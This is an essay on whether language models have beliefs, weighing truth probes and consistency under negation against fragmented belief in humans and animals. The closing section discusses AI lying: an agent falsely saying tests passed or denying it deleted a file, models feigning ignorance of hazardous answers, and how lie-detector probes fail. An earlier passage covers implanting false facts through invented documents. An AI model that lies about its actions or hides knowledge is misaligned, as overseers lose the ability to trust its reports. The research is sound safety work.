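Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that beliefs and desires are relations to sentence-like representations in the mind. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the version that researchers now apply to language models. On this version, a belief is a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause other things to happen, and plays a particular role in the system. Philosophers often picture the role as a box. A model with "The backup has finished" in its belief box deletes the originals, while a model with the same sentence in its desire box starts a backup.

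Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical state comes to have content. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he started from the kind of information that exists wherever one thing varies reliably with another. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains, this doesn't require any cognitive system. Beliefs can be false, whereas a state that sometimes occurs when p is false doesn't carry the information that p. Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when it occurs only if p, and can then occur by mistake later. Fodor objected that some of the things that later trigger the state by mistake would also have triggered it during learning if they had been present, so it may have meant "p or something that looks like p" all along.

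Truth probes face the same problem with negation. Suppose that some state in a model is active for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It might represent truth and be wrong about the negated sentence, or it might represent that Paris and France are associated and be right both times. It carries the same information either way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added that a state represents something if it indicates that thing and learning gave it control over behavior for that reason. Applying this to a language model means examining how the later layers learned to use the state.

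### How one mind can store p and not-p

If beliefs are stored representations, a mind can store two that contradict each other. A model might learn from older textbooks that Pluto is a planet and from newer ones that it isn't, and keep both representations because no process compares them. It could then answer differently depending on which textbooks a question resembles. If each representation guides the model's reasoning whenever it is active, a representationalist can say that the model believes both.

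In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes inactive beliefs from active judgements. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but she isn't actively judging that it is. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode inactive beliefs and its activations would encode active judgements. A truth probe reads activations, so at best it detects a judgement. If the model misjudges "Paris is not in France", it may have processed that sentence incorrectly while the fact stored in its weights is unaffected.

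The role of a belief still requires some sensitivity to negation. Many philosophers think a symbol means "not" because of how a mind reasons with it. If a representation of "The backup has not finished" had exactly the same effects on a model's later computations as one of "The backup has finished", there would be no reason to think that the model represented the negation. Beliefs also normally affect one another. If both representations were active together and the model kept relying on both, at least one of them would not be playing the role of a belief. Contradictions between separate conversations are therefore much easier to reconcile with representationalism than a complete failure to respond to "not".

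A believer may not need an internal symbol for "not". Chalmers wants to count map-like representations, such as those a mouse may have of places, as closely related to beliefs. A map that shows Paris in France rules out Paris being in Japan without containing any negation. A model that stored geography this way would need a further step to judge "Paris is not in Japan", and could make a mistake in that step even if its map was accurate.

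### Information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers need a way to tell whether a pattern of activations has the right role. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three conditions for a pattern to represent a property of the input:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
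3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to work, something in the model has to represent parts of speech, the rest of the model has to use that representation, and it has to misrepresent "waltzes" in this case. Harding treats the layers up to a given point as the part that produces the representation and the later layers as the part that uses it. To test for use, she proposes removing the information about the property from the activation, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and seeing how this affects the later layers.

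She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and they concern what parts of a system represent, not what the whole system believes. Levinstein and Herrmann extended them to belief by taking the property to be truth. The extended conditions explain what is wrong in their story of a forecaster who reverses his uncle's predictions. The forecaster's predictions meet the information condition but not the use condition, because the uncle doesn't rely on them when he buys stocks.

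The corrected verdicts of an inverted probe may fail the use condition too, because the model may never compute them itself.

Information alone can't show which of two systems is making a mistake. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a person wearing prisms that swap left and right, who at first reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her internal states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, and a decoder trained on her brain could locate the object just as well. We can tell that she has misperceived its position only because she reaches the wrong way.

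Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation condition redundant for belief, because anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition for a different reason, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. Both may be right about the definition, but the possibility of error still matters in practice when we test negation. To say that a model misrepresents the truth of "Paris is not in France", we have to rule out that it correctly represents something else.

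An intervention could help to decide. Suppose researchers push the activation for a sentence in the direction that the probe reads as "true":

| What the direction represents | Effect on "Paris is in Japan" | Effect on "Paris is not in Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | More likely to accept | More likely to accept |
| Association between the words | More likely to accept | Less likely to accept |

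The predictions differ only for the negated sentence, so an experiment that steers a model on affirmative sentences alone can't distinguish the two.

Showing that a model uses a representation is harder for belief than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that there is no equally simple prediction for truth, because what a model does also depends on its goals. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them.

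### The missing premise

Put as an argument, the step from a failed probe to a model without beliefs looks like this:

1. The probe gives inconsistent verdicts on statements and their negations.
2. A probe that read the model's beliefs would give mostly consistent verdicts.
3. So the probe does not read the model's beliefs.
4. So the model has no beliefs.

The second premise is open to question, since the model's beliefs might themselves be inconsistent. Even if we grant it, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that this probe would have found the model's beliefs if it had any. Levinstein and Herrmann don't make this mistake, since they report that their probes failed but still treat whether language models have beliefs as an open question.

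How strongly a probe's failure on the negation test counts against a model having beliefs depends on how likely the probe was to pass if the model had them. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the model has beliefs, and that a probe would pass 5% of the time if it had none. If the probe would pass 95% of the time if the model had beliefs, a failure lowers the probability of beliefs to 5%. If it would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 42%. Ten more failures by probes of the same design would add little evidence, because they would probably all fail for the same reason.

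One reason early probes could easily have missed a belief is that a probe may have the wrong design. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. With the same training settings, a linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, and an attention probe, which learns how to combine activations from many tokens, was right 87.98% of the time. To check that the attention probe wasn't working out the answers itself, the researchers trained another on random labels, and it did no better than chance. Anyone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the information. These probes were trained to predict the model's answer rather than whether a statement is true, but a truth probe could fail for the same reason.

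Levinstein and Herrmann may also have probed the wrong layers, since they used only the last few layers of LLaMA 30B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from later work on Llama-3-8B that truth is easy to read from the early to middle layers, and that the information is then either lost or converted to a form that a linear probe can't separate.

Finally, researchers may probe for the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede mention a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results depending on whether they probed for black and white pieces or for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. The model represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move, so a given black piece switches from "mine" to "theirs" after every turn. A linear probe for "black" trained only on black's turns would therefore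 be inverted on white's, even though the model still tracks the board. Truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences can fail in the same way, with the word "not" taking the place of whose turn it is.

### Several representations, or none at a single layer

A model might keep track of truth without having a single representation that a probe could find. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model uses different methods for different subjects, it has beliefs in a sense, but it doesn't have one belief-like representation.

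A model need not represent the truth of every sentence at the same layer. To evaluate "A and B", it might first evaluate A and B separately and combine the results at a later layer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that probes work better at later layers for logically more complex sentences. If "not" works in the same way, a probe at a fixed layer could pick up the final evaluation of "Paris is in France" but only an intermediate evaluation of "Paris is not in France". The two scores would then be inconsistent because they came from different stages of the computation. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a method as uniform if it specified which layer to read for each kind of sentence.

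Beliefs could also be spread across the attention heads. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. That makes about 8.2 million numbers. A standard probe reads the activation at a single layer, which has 8,192 numbers, about a thousandth as many. Much of the information in the streams presumably ends up in the activations anyway, but a probe on one activation could miss information the model hasn't yet combined.

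This reply can't excuse every failure, because if a belief could be anywhere and in any form, no experiment would count against it. A powerful enough probe with access to every activation could also itself compute whether a sentence is true, since the early activations contain nearly all the information in the sentence. On the representationalist account, the scattered pieces must work together as a belief does, so changing them should change the model's answers and any plans or calculations that depend on the same fact. If researchers tested for this throughout a model and found nothing, they would have good evidence that it had no beliefs in the representationalist sense.

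### Testing all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Probes trained on varied data yielded truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use.

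Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They used calibrated probes, whose scores match how often the statements are true, and cross-dataset probing, in which a probe is trained on one set of statements and tested on another. Calibration makes a probe's scores easier to compare with credences. Cross-dataset probing is harder to interpret as a test of coherence, because a probe's failure to transfer may reflect only a lack of uniformity.

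Whether moderate coherence is enough depends on where the inconsistencies are. Suppose a probe's scores for a statement and its negation should sum to 1 but are off by 0.1 on average. Every pair might be off by 0.1, which could easily be noise in the probe. Or nine pairs in ten might sum to exactly 1, while both sentences in the tenth score 1. If the model also acted on both of those sentences, it would have a real conflict, although perhaps only on that subject. Neither result would rule out beliefs on a representationalist account, which allows contradictory beliefs. Moderate coherence would be a more serious problem if it came from a representation that was unaffected by "not" throughout.

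The results looked particularly encouraging for single attention heads, which suggests that probing whole activations may hide some of the relevant structure. Vicidomini similarly found that in small models, around the layers where truth was easiest to read, attention output was about as informative as MLP output, or more so. He cautions that this isn't yet causal evidence.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalism defines mental states by their causes and effects, so steering experiments are the right kind of evidence for belief on that account. The experiments would be stronger evidence that a model represents truth if steering its activations towards "true" made it accept both affirmative and negated sentences.

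### Implanted facts

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared telling the model the claim in its instructions, editing particular weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true.

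*Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* measures "belief depth", which has three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses a claim implanted in it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, or whether the model keeps the claim when challenged, including over four rounds of debate with another model. The third is whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles its representations of ordinary truths.

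Editing the weights directly did poorly because it often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others. Instructions worked well for related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Training on documents worked best. Models usually kept the implanted claims even when the researchers told them they had been trained on something false. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

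For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on ordinary facts and applied it to pairs of incompatible claims. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original true claim as false. This is close to a test of consistency under negation, but the claims can conflict without the word "not", as when one gives a temperature of 450°F and the other 350°F, so a probe insensitive to "not" could still pass.

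Claims from instructions and from training documents both passed this test in most cases, so judging by the probe alone, the instructions had worked about as well as the training. Only the challenges showed that the model would readily give up claims it had been given in instructions. Relying on a probe can therefore lead researchers to attribute too much belief when the probe works, or too little when it fails.

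Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to look for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". For example, a probe could pick up stylistic traces of their invented documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

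The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A representationalist could say that the model had stored both the true law and the false one, and that each task retrieved a different one. If so, the model may have believed two incompatible things. It might instead have believed only the true law and used the false one because its training had taught it to answer that way.

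### Whether the search still needs behavior

Chalmers calls the broader project propositional interpretability. It aims to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as what they believe, want and suppose. His central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time.

A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify what a system believes, because it can miss negation. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A log of a system's thoughts therefore has to record whole propositions, along with the system's attitude to each. For example, a thermostat may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, and we couldn't understand its behavior if we confused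 the two. Truth probes address only a small part of this problem, because the researcher supplies the proposition and looks for one kind of attitude.

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can identify its attitudes without much more attention to its behavior. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. An accepted claim can guide behavior across many subjects and fit with other accepted claims, so a probe could easily mistake it for a belief. We tell the two apart by changing the situation, because acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and should stay much the same across contexts.

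Some writers compare the search for beliefs inside models to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never lead anyone to discover flight. Biologists need to know that birds fly before they can work out what feathers contribute to flight.

This seems right as a point about evidence, and the better experiments already reflect it. Slocum and colleagues read the model's activations but also changed the task and the pressure on the model. Steering experiments also need some behavior to measure. But needing behavior to identify a belief doesn't mean that the belief consists of behavior, just as infections didn't consist of symptoms when doctors could identify them only by their symptoms.

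The two theories also disagree about some possible models. A model might answer every question about Paris correctly, with and without "not", because it has stored a separate answer to each. It would pass any behavioral test of consistency under negation, but a representationalist would want to know whether its answers depend on a common representation of where Paris is. Researchers could test this by altering whatever makes the model accept "Paris is in France" and checking whether it also begins to accept "Paris is not in France". If its answer to the negated sentence stayed the same, the model's consistency would come from separately memorized answers.

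## Human and animal believers who fail the requirement

Ordinary adults have beliefs if anyone does. If they fail a condition for having beliefs, either the condition is too strong or it applies only in some circumstances. Most people would also say that one-year-olds and dogs have beliefs, although nobody can test them with negated sentences.

### Forbidding and not allowing

The pollster Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% opposed allowing the speeches, but in the second only 54% favored forbidding them, as *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts.

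In Rugg's 1941 study, one group was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another was asked whether it should forbid them. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one question. But if the two groups were alike, 75% of people would have declined to allow the speeches and 46% would have declined to forbid them. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of people would have done both.

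*Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews the many attempts to repeat this result. The gap varies a lot in size and sometimes reverses, but a meta-analysis found that people generally lean towards "no" on both questions. Other wordings often produce the opposite bias. In a 1974 study, people judged either a positive statement, such as "Unit pricing is beneficial to a majority of consumers", or the same statement with "not". On seven of the twelve statements, they were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one.

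In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a comparable group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. At least 17% would therefore have agreed with both statements, which can't both be true.

Survey researchers did not conclude that these people had no opinions. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the wording changes the opinion people retrieve or only how they turn it into an answer, and her results supported the second explanation. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, also analysed response times and proposed that people need to feel more strongly before they will say "yes" to forbidding something. Someone who mildly disapproves of the speeches could then say "no" to both questions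 while having one stable attitude.

Huang's experiments supported the same kind of explanation for models biased towards the word "no". Accepting it for people but refusing to consider it for models would be inconsistent. In both cases, though, the explanation needs independent evidence of a stable attitude, such as answers in other formats.

### Probabilities for an event and its complement

Psychologists have also tested the requirement as it applies to credences. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, concluded that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities sum to 1, while their probabilities for three or more usually sum to more than 1. Later results fit this pattern less neatly.

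Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. They read about eight people, each of whom belonged to either Group A or Group B, and estimated the probability of each group. In one problem, 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B had a certain attribute, the two groups were equally large, and the person had the attribute. The correct probabilities are:

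Group A: 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02) ≈ 0.95

Group B: 0.02 / (0.42 + 0.02) ≈ 0.05

A common mistake is to report the original figures, 42% and 2%, which sum to only 0.44. People who do this are answering a different question, which is how common the attribute is in each group. On the four problems where this mistake would make the sum too low, the trainees' probabilities summed to 0.83 on average, compared with 0.91 over all eight problems.

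Of the trainees, excluding three who mostly answered "fifty-fifty", 54% gave probabilities that summed to 1 on every problem. This figure may overstate their consistency, since the two questions came one after the other, and Mandel notes that people do worse when unrelated questions come in between.

People can also meet the requirement by making their numbers add up. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that the probabilities people give a claim and its negation can sum to 1 even when their underlying feelings of certainty don't behave as opposites. In his first experiment, such a mismatch appeared when people expressed their certainty in words. Many people know that the two percentages should add up to 100, but there is no equally familiar rule for combining "quite likely" with "fairly unlikely".

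On some tasks, people now do far worse than language models. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used data from 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had estimated how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win particular states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions and asked it to play each participant.

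| Average distance from a sum of 1 | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| The four possible combinations of winners in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

A third candidate could in principle have won a state, but allowing for that would make the sums too low, and most of the human sums were too high.

GPT-5 had an advantage, however, because the researchers kept its seven most recent answers in the prompt. The six questions about single states came first, so whenever it estimated Trump's chances in Ohio after Biden's, the earlier number was still in the prompt and it could subtract that number from 100. Its near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that it would have been consistent in separate conversations.

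Even so, a strict requirement on credences would make GPT-5 a better candidate for having beliefs about the election than the people it was playing. Few would accept this, since many of those people presumably had strong views about who would win and acted on them. The credence version works better as a norm that believers often break than as a condition for having beliefs.

### Lewis and the railroad

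David Lewis's "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) describes a contradiction in his own beliefs that wasn't a slip or an effect of wording. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railroad would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the third would be false.

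In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. But Lewis didn't believe everything, and he didn't believe the obviously impossible combination of the three claims either. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railroad in another, and the belief that they were parallel in both.

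| | Fragment with the street | Fragment with the railroad |
|---|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs roughly east-west | Accepted | Ruled out |
| The railroad runs roughly north-south | Ruled out | Accepted |
| The two are roughly parallel | Accepted | Accepted |

Each fragment is consistent, but one contains the claim that the railroad runs roughly north-south, and the other implies that it doesn't. Across both fragments, then, Lewis believed a claim and was committed to its negation, without being confused about the word "not".

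Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He understood beliefs partly as dispositions to act, and a person can be disposed to act on one picture of the world in some situations and on a different one in others. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains, Stalnaker also used fragmentation to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since they can't combine premises that are in different fragments.

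In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), Egan applies the idea to every case in which someone can use information for some purposes but not for others. He had argued in 2008 that fragmentation can even be an advantage, because our senses and other sources sometimes mislead us, and an error does less damage if it stays in one fragment than if it spreads to everything else we believe.

Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that to explain what someone does, we need to say what information she has and under what conditions she can access it. In one of their examples, a bank manager turns the dials of a safe correctly. She might be able to use the combination with her hands on the dials but not when a colleague asks her to write it down.

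In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice the person might face. If each function obeys the laws of probability, then for any situation s:

Cr_s(p) + Cr_s(not-p) = 1

A person's credences in a claim and its negation need not sum to 1 when they are measured in different situations. Suppose that Lewis's credence that the railroad ran north-south was 0.9 when he thought about trains and 0.1 when he thought about the street. A researcher who asked for his credence in the claim in the first situation, and in its negation in the second, would get 0.9 both times. These sum to 1.8, even though Lewis was coherent in each situation.

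Fragmentation can't explain every failure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and the positions of the pieces together settle which move is better. The player takes both into account but fails to work out what follows from them. Fragmentation could explain his mistake only if he were ignorant of one or the other when he chose.

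Many of the models' failures under negation look more like the chess player's. When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the same prompt contains both the word "not" and the information about Spain.

### Telling fragmentation from noise

Two conflicting answers can come from separate fragments of belief, random variation or a wording bias. A single pair of answers is compatible with all three causes, but repeated questions can distinguish them.

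| Source of the conflict | Same question repeated in one situation | Different situations | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Answers change | Answers change about as often | Answers change about as often |
| Wording bias | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Answers shift in a predictable direction |
| Fragmentation | Answers stay the same | Answers conflict in a predictable way | Answers stay the same |

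PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes experiments in which political scientists Jenke and King asked people the same question twice in one survey, with a few unrelated questions in between. Roughly a quarter changed their answer. If answers to a negated question were equally unstable, about a quarter of people would seem to contradict themselves on a question and its negation, even if everyone understood "not" perfectly. Only a higher rate of contradiction would need another explanation.

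Random variation doesn't explain Rugg's result. If people were equally likely to misreport their views on both questions, the two groups should still have opposed the speeches in equal numbers. Instead, opposition differed by 21 points depending on how the question was worded.

To find fragmentation in a language model, researchers would have to vary the situation and keep the question fixed. For example, they could ask the model whether a railroad runs north-south, once while it is planning a train journey and once while it is giving directions along a street. If the model reliably gave opposite answers in the two settings, but within each setting answered the question and its negation consistently, fragmentation would be a good explanation.

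Most tests of negation instead keep the setting fixed and add "not". Claiming that "not" itself activates a different fragment would be no better than assigning each answer to a separate believer.

### Believers with no word for "not"

Babies and animals fail the requirement in another way, because they have no attitudes to negated sentences. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024), in *The development of negation in language and thought*, separate the ability to think that something is not the case from the ability to put that thought into words, which the requirement does not distinguish.

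According to *The road to negation*, the traditional view is that children first use negation to refuse things or to remark that something is gone, and only later to deny that a statement is true, although recent studies suggest that the order varies. A child who doesn't yet use "not" to deny things may lack the concept of negation, or may have it without knowing which word expresses it. Gomes examines the second possibility in *How to Learn Nothing*.

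In *Animal reasoning and proto-logic*, José Luis Bermúdez (2006) argues that creatures without language could reason without using logical concepts. In place of negation, he suggests, they could use pairs of contraries such as "present" and "absent". An animal can expect a predator to be absent from a waterhole without thinking "It is not the case that the predator is present", as long as it has two representations that it never relies on together.

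Such an animal would meet the ban on believing both of two incompatible things.

Morales, in *Animal Reasoning*, objects that representing absence is already too close to logical negation. He points to experiments on false belief, pretense and communication in which non-human primates struggled with things that weren't there. He proposes instead that animals use judgements of similarity to compare what they perceive with what they expected. An animal could notice that a predator isn't there because the scene doesn't match its expectation, without representing an absence as such.

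In the simplest experiments on reasoning by elimination, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. Great apes often choose the other cup. They may have reasoned "It's in A or B, it isn't in A, so it's in B", or they may simply avoid a cup they have seen is empty.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey separated these explanations in 2016 with four cups. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then showed the child that A was empty. A child who only avoids A should choose B about a third of the time. A child who works out that B must contain a sticker should always choose it, because C and D each have only a 50% chance of containing one. Children aged three to five chose B more often than they would have by guessing, but those aged two and a half did not.

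Other methods suggest that children can rule out alternatives at an earlier age. In 2018, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops. A cup scooped up one of them from behind a screen, leaving only its top visible. When the screen dropped and revealed the other object, the infants could work out which one was in the cup, and they looked longer if it turned out to be the wrong one. In *A Continuity in Logical Development* (2024), Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda found that 36 children aged 2.3 to 3.2 years ruled out alternatives when learning words, learning facts about a person and finding the winner of a race. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* cites evidence of similar inferences in baboons and grey parrots.

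This evidence doesn't settle whether infants or animals have a concept of negation. Seeing that one cup is empty could make the other more attractive without any step that corresponds to "not", and longer looking can have several causes. But whether or not they have the concept, they treat what they have seen as evidence against one possibility and for another, which seems to be enough for a simple belief about where something is.

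Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be false, and that this understanding requires language. On his view, a dog barking up the wrong tree doesn't believe that the cat is there. If he was right, animals are not counterexamples to the requirement. But his argument also implies that infants who search for hidden toys have no beliefs, and many philosophers take that as a reason to reject it.

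### Limiting the requirement to sentences

The evidence from people and animals supports a conditional version of the requirement. If we attribute beliefs to a subject because of its responses to sentences, those responses should mostly be consistent under negation. If we rely on its choices instead, they should be consistent in a comparable way. For example, a dog that waits at the door at six every evening should not also behave at six as if nobody were coming. The requirement about sentences doesn't apply to the dog, because it can't accept or reject a sentence such as "Nobody is coming."

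These human and animal cases don't exempt language models from the requirement, since most of the evidence for models' beliefs consists of responses to sentences. They do mean that a model's handling of "not" matters less when there is other good evidence, such as its choices in a long task. Someone who cites a model's fluent answers as evidence that it has beliefs can't dismiss its contradictory answers as irrelevant.

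The condition also assumes that the subject understands the sentences. A two-year-old who answers "yes" both to "Is the ball in the box?" and to "Is the ball not in the box?" may still have a belief about the ball and look for it in the right place. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for the same failure in current models, because they use "not" well in their own writing.

### Repairing a contradiction

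People who contradict themselves usually try to fix the contradiction once someone points it out. A critic of attributing beliefs to models could argue that this matters more than the original lapse. Fixing a contradiction can involve more than picking one of two conflicting claims. When Lewis noticed the conflict in his beliefs about Princeton, he gave up his beliefs about the directions of Nassau Street and the railroad, kept his belief that the two were parallel, and came to think that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

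Mandel's experiment provides some evidence that correcting one kind of inconsistency can reduce another. Between the two sets of problems, a short tutorial showed the trainees how to lay out the numbers in a tree diagram and explained that probabilities for complementary possibilities should sum to 100%. Afterwards, 83% gave probabilities that summed to 100% on every problem, up from 54%. The tutorial didn't mention choices, but the share of trainees who always chose the group they had rated more probable also rose, from 53% to 83%. The experiment had no comparison group without the tutorial, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

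People don't repair every inconsistency, however. In one experiment, people rated it more probable that a woman called Linda was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Imannezhad and colleagues note that this mistake has persisted despite many attempts to make the question clearer. Even after an explanation, it can be hard to feel the mistake as a contradiction, unlike a plain "p and not-p".

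To test whether a model has the same ability, researchers could show it two of its own conflicting answers without saying which is wrong. Retracting one would be weak evidence, because models trained to please users may back down whenever challenged. The researchers would therefore need a control with answers that only seem to conflict. For example, "The street runs east-west" and "The railroad runs north-south" are compatible unless the two are parallel. A model that can repair contradictions should defend both answers in the control, and revise something only when it also accepts that the street and the railroad are parallel.

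The revision should also affect other answers. If the model's revised answer is that the railroad runs northeast-southwest, the map it draws and the compass bearing it gives for a train should match. What it gives up should depend on the evidence rather than on which answer it gave first.

Lewis presumably still had his corrected belief the next day, but a model with no memory between conversations starts each one from the same weights and may contradict itself again in the same way. A successful repair would therefore be evidence about what the model believes within that conversation. To show that the correction had lasted, researchers would have to find it in new conversations, either after further training or when the model can read notes it saved for itself.

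## Honesty and lie detection

If a coding agent tells its user that the tests passed when they failed, it has said something false. On the usual definition, it has lied only if it believed that they failed, so a model without beliefs could not lie. If the agent misread the results, it made a mistake, and its developers would need to make it more accurate rather than more honest.

Definitions differ on whether a lie also needs an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* requires the speaker to intend the listener to accept the statement as true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) leave out intentions and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. By their definition, an agent that reports that the tests passed while wrongly believing they failed has stated a knowing falsehood, even though its report is true.

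### Detecting lies or detecting trouble

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain hidden goal. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, which it could be even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehavior.

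A single dangerous action may be a mistake that won't happen again, but evidence that the model also held a dangerous goal suggests that it will try again. But developers ultimately want to prevent harm, and a model might have a bad goal that it doesn't know about. It could honestly deny having that goal, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it.

Only the strong hope requires a detector to read beliefs. Researchers can test a detector of the weaker kind by checking whether it flags the conversations in which a model did something harmful. Such a detector doesn't have to be consistent under negation, as long as it gets the most important cases right. But it may get those cases wrong when the lie is a denial.

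### When the lie is a denial

Suppose an agent has deleted a user's file and says, "I did not delete the file." This is a false negated sentence. If a truth probe inverts under negation, it will classify the sentence as true:

| What the agent did | What it says | Correct verdict | Verdict of an inverting probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the file | "I deleted the file" | Honest | Honest |
| Deleted the file | "I did not delete the file" | Lie | Honest |
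| Left the file alone | "I did not delete the file" | Honest | Lie |
| Left the file alone | "I deleted the file" | Lie | Lie |

This is only a prediction, because the experiments that found inversion used general facts, such as the locations of cities, and a model may represent its own actions differently.

If the prediction is right, the probe's result depends only on whether the agent deleted the file. An investigator who didn't know about the inversion would trust the agents that had deleted files and accuse those that hadn't.

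In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. In this part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. The benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12 at telling these lies from honest answers, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

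That looks like the predicted failure, but the wording of the replies could also explain it. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, so "I do not know" was a strong sign of a lie. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that for any reason scored "I do not know" as more honest than "I know" would therefore tend to score lies as more honest than honest answers. The result also depended on the layer. A probe trained the same way on layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936, although it flagged none of the 139 lies when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

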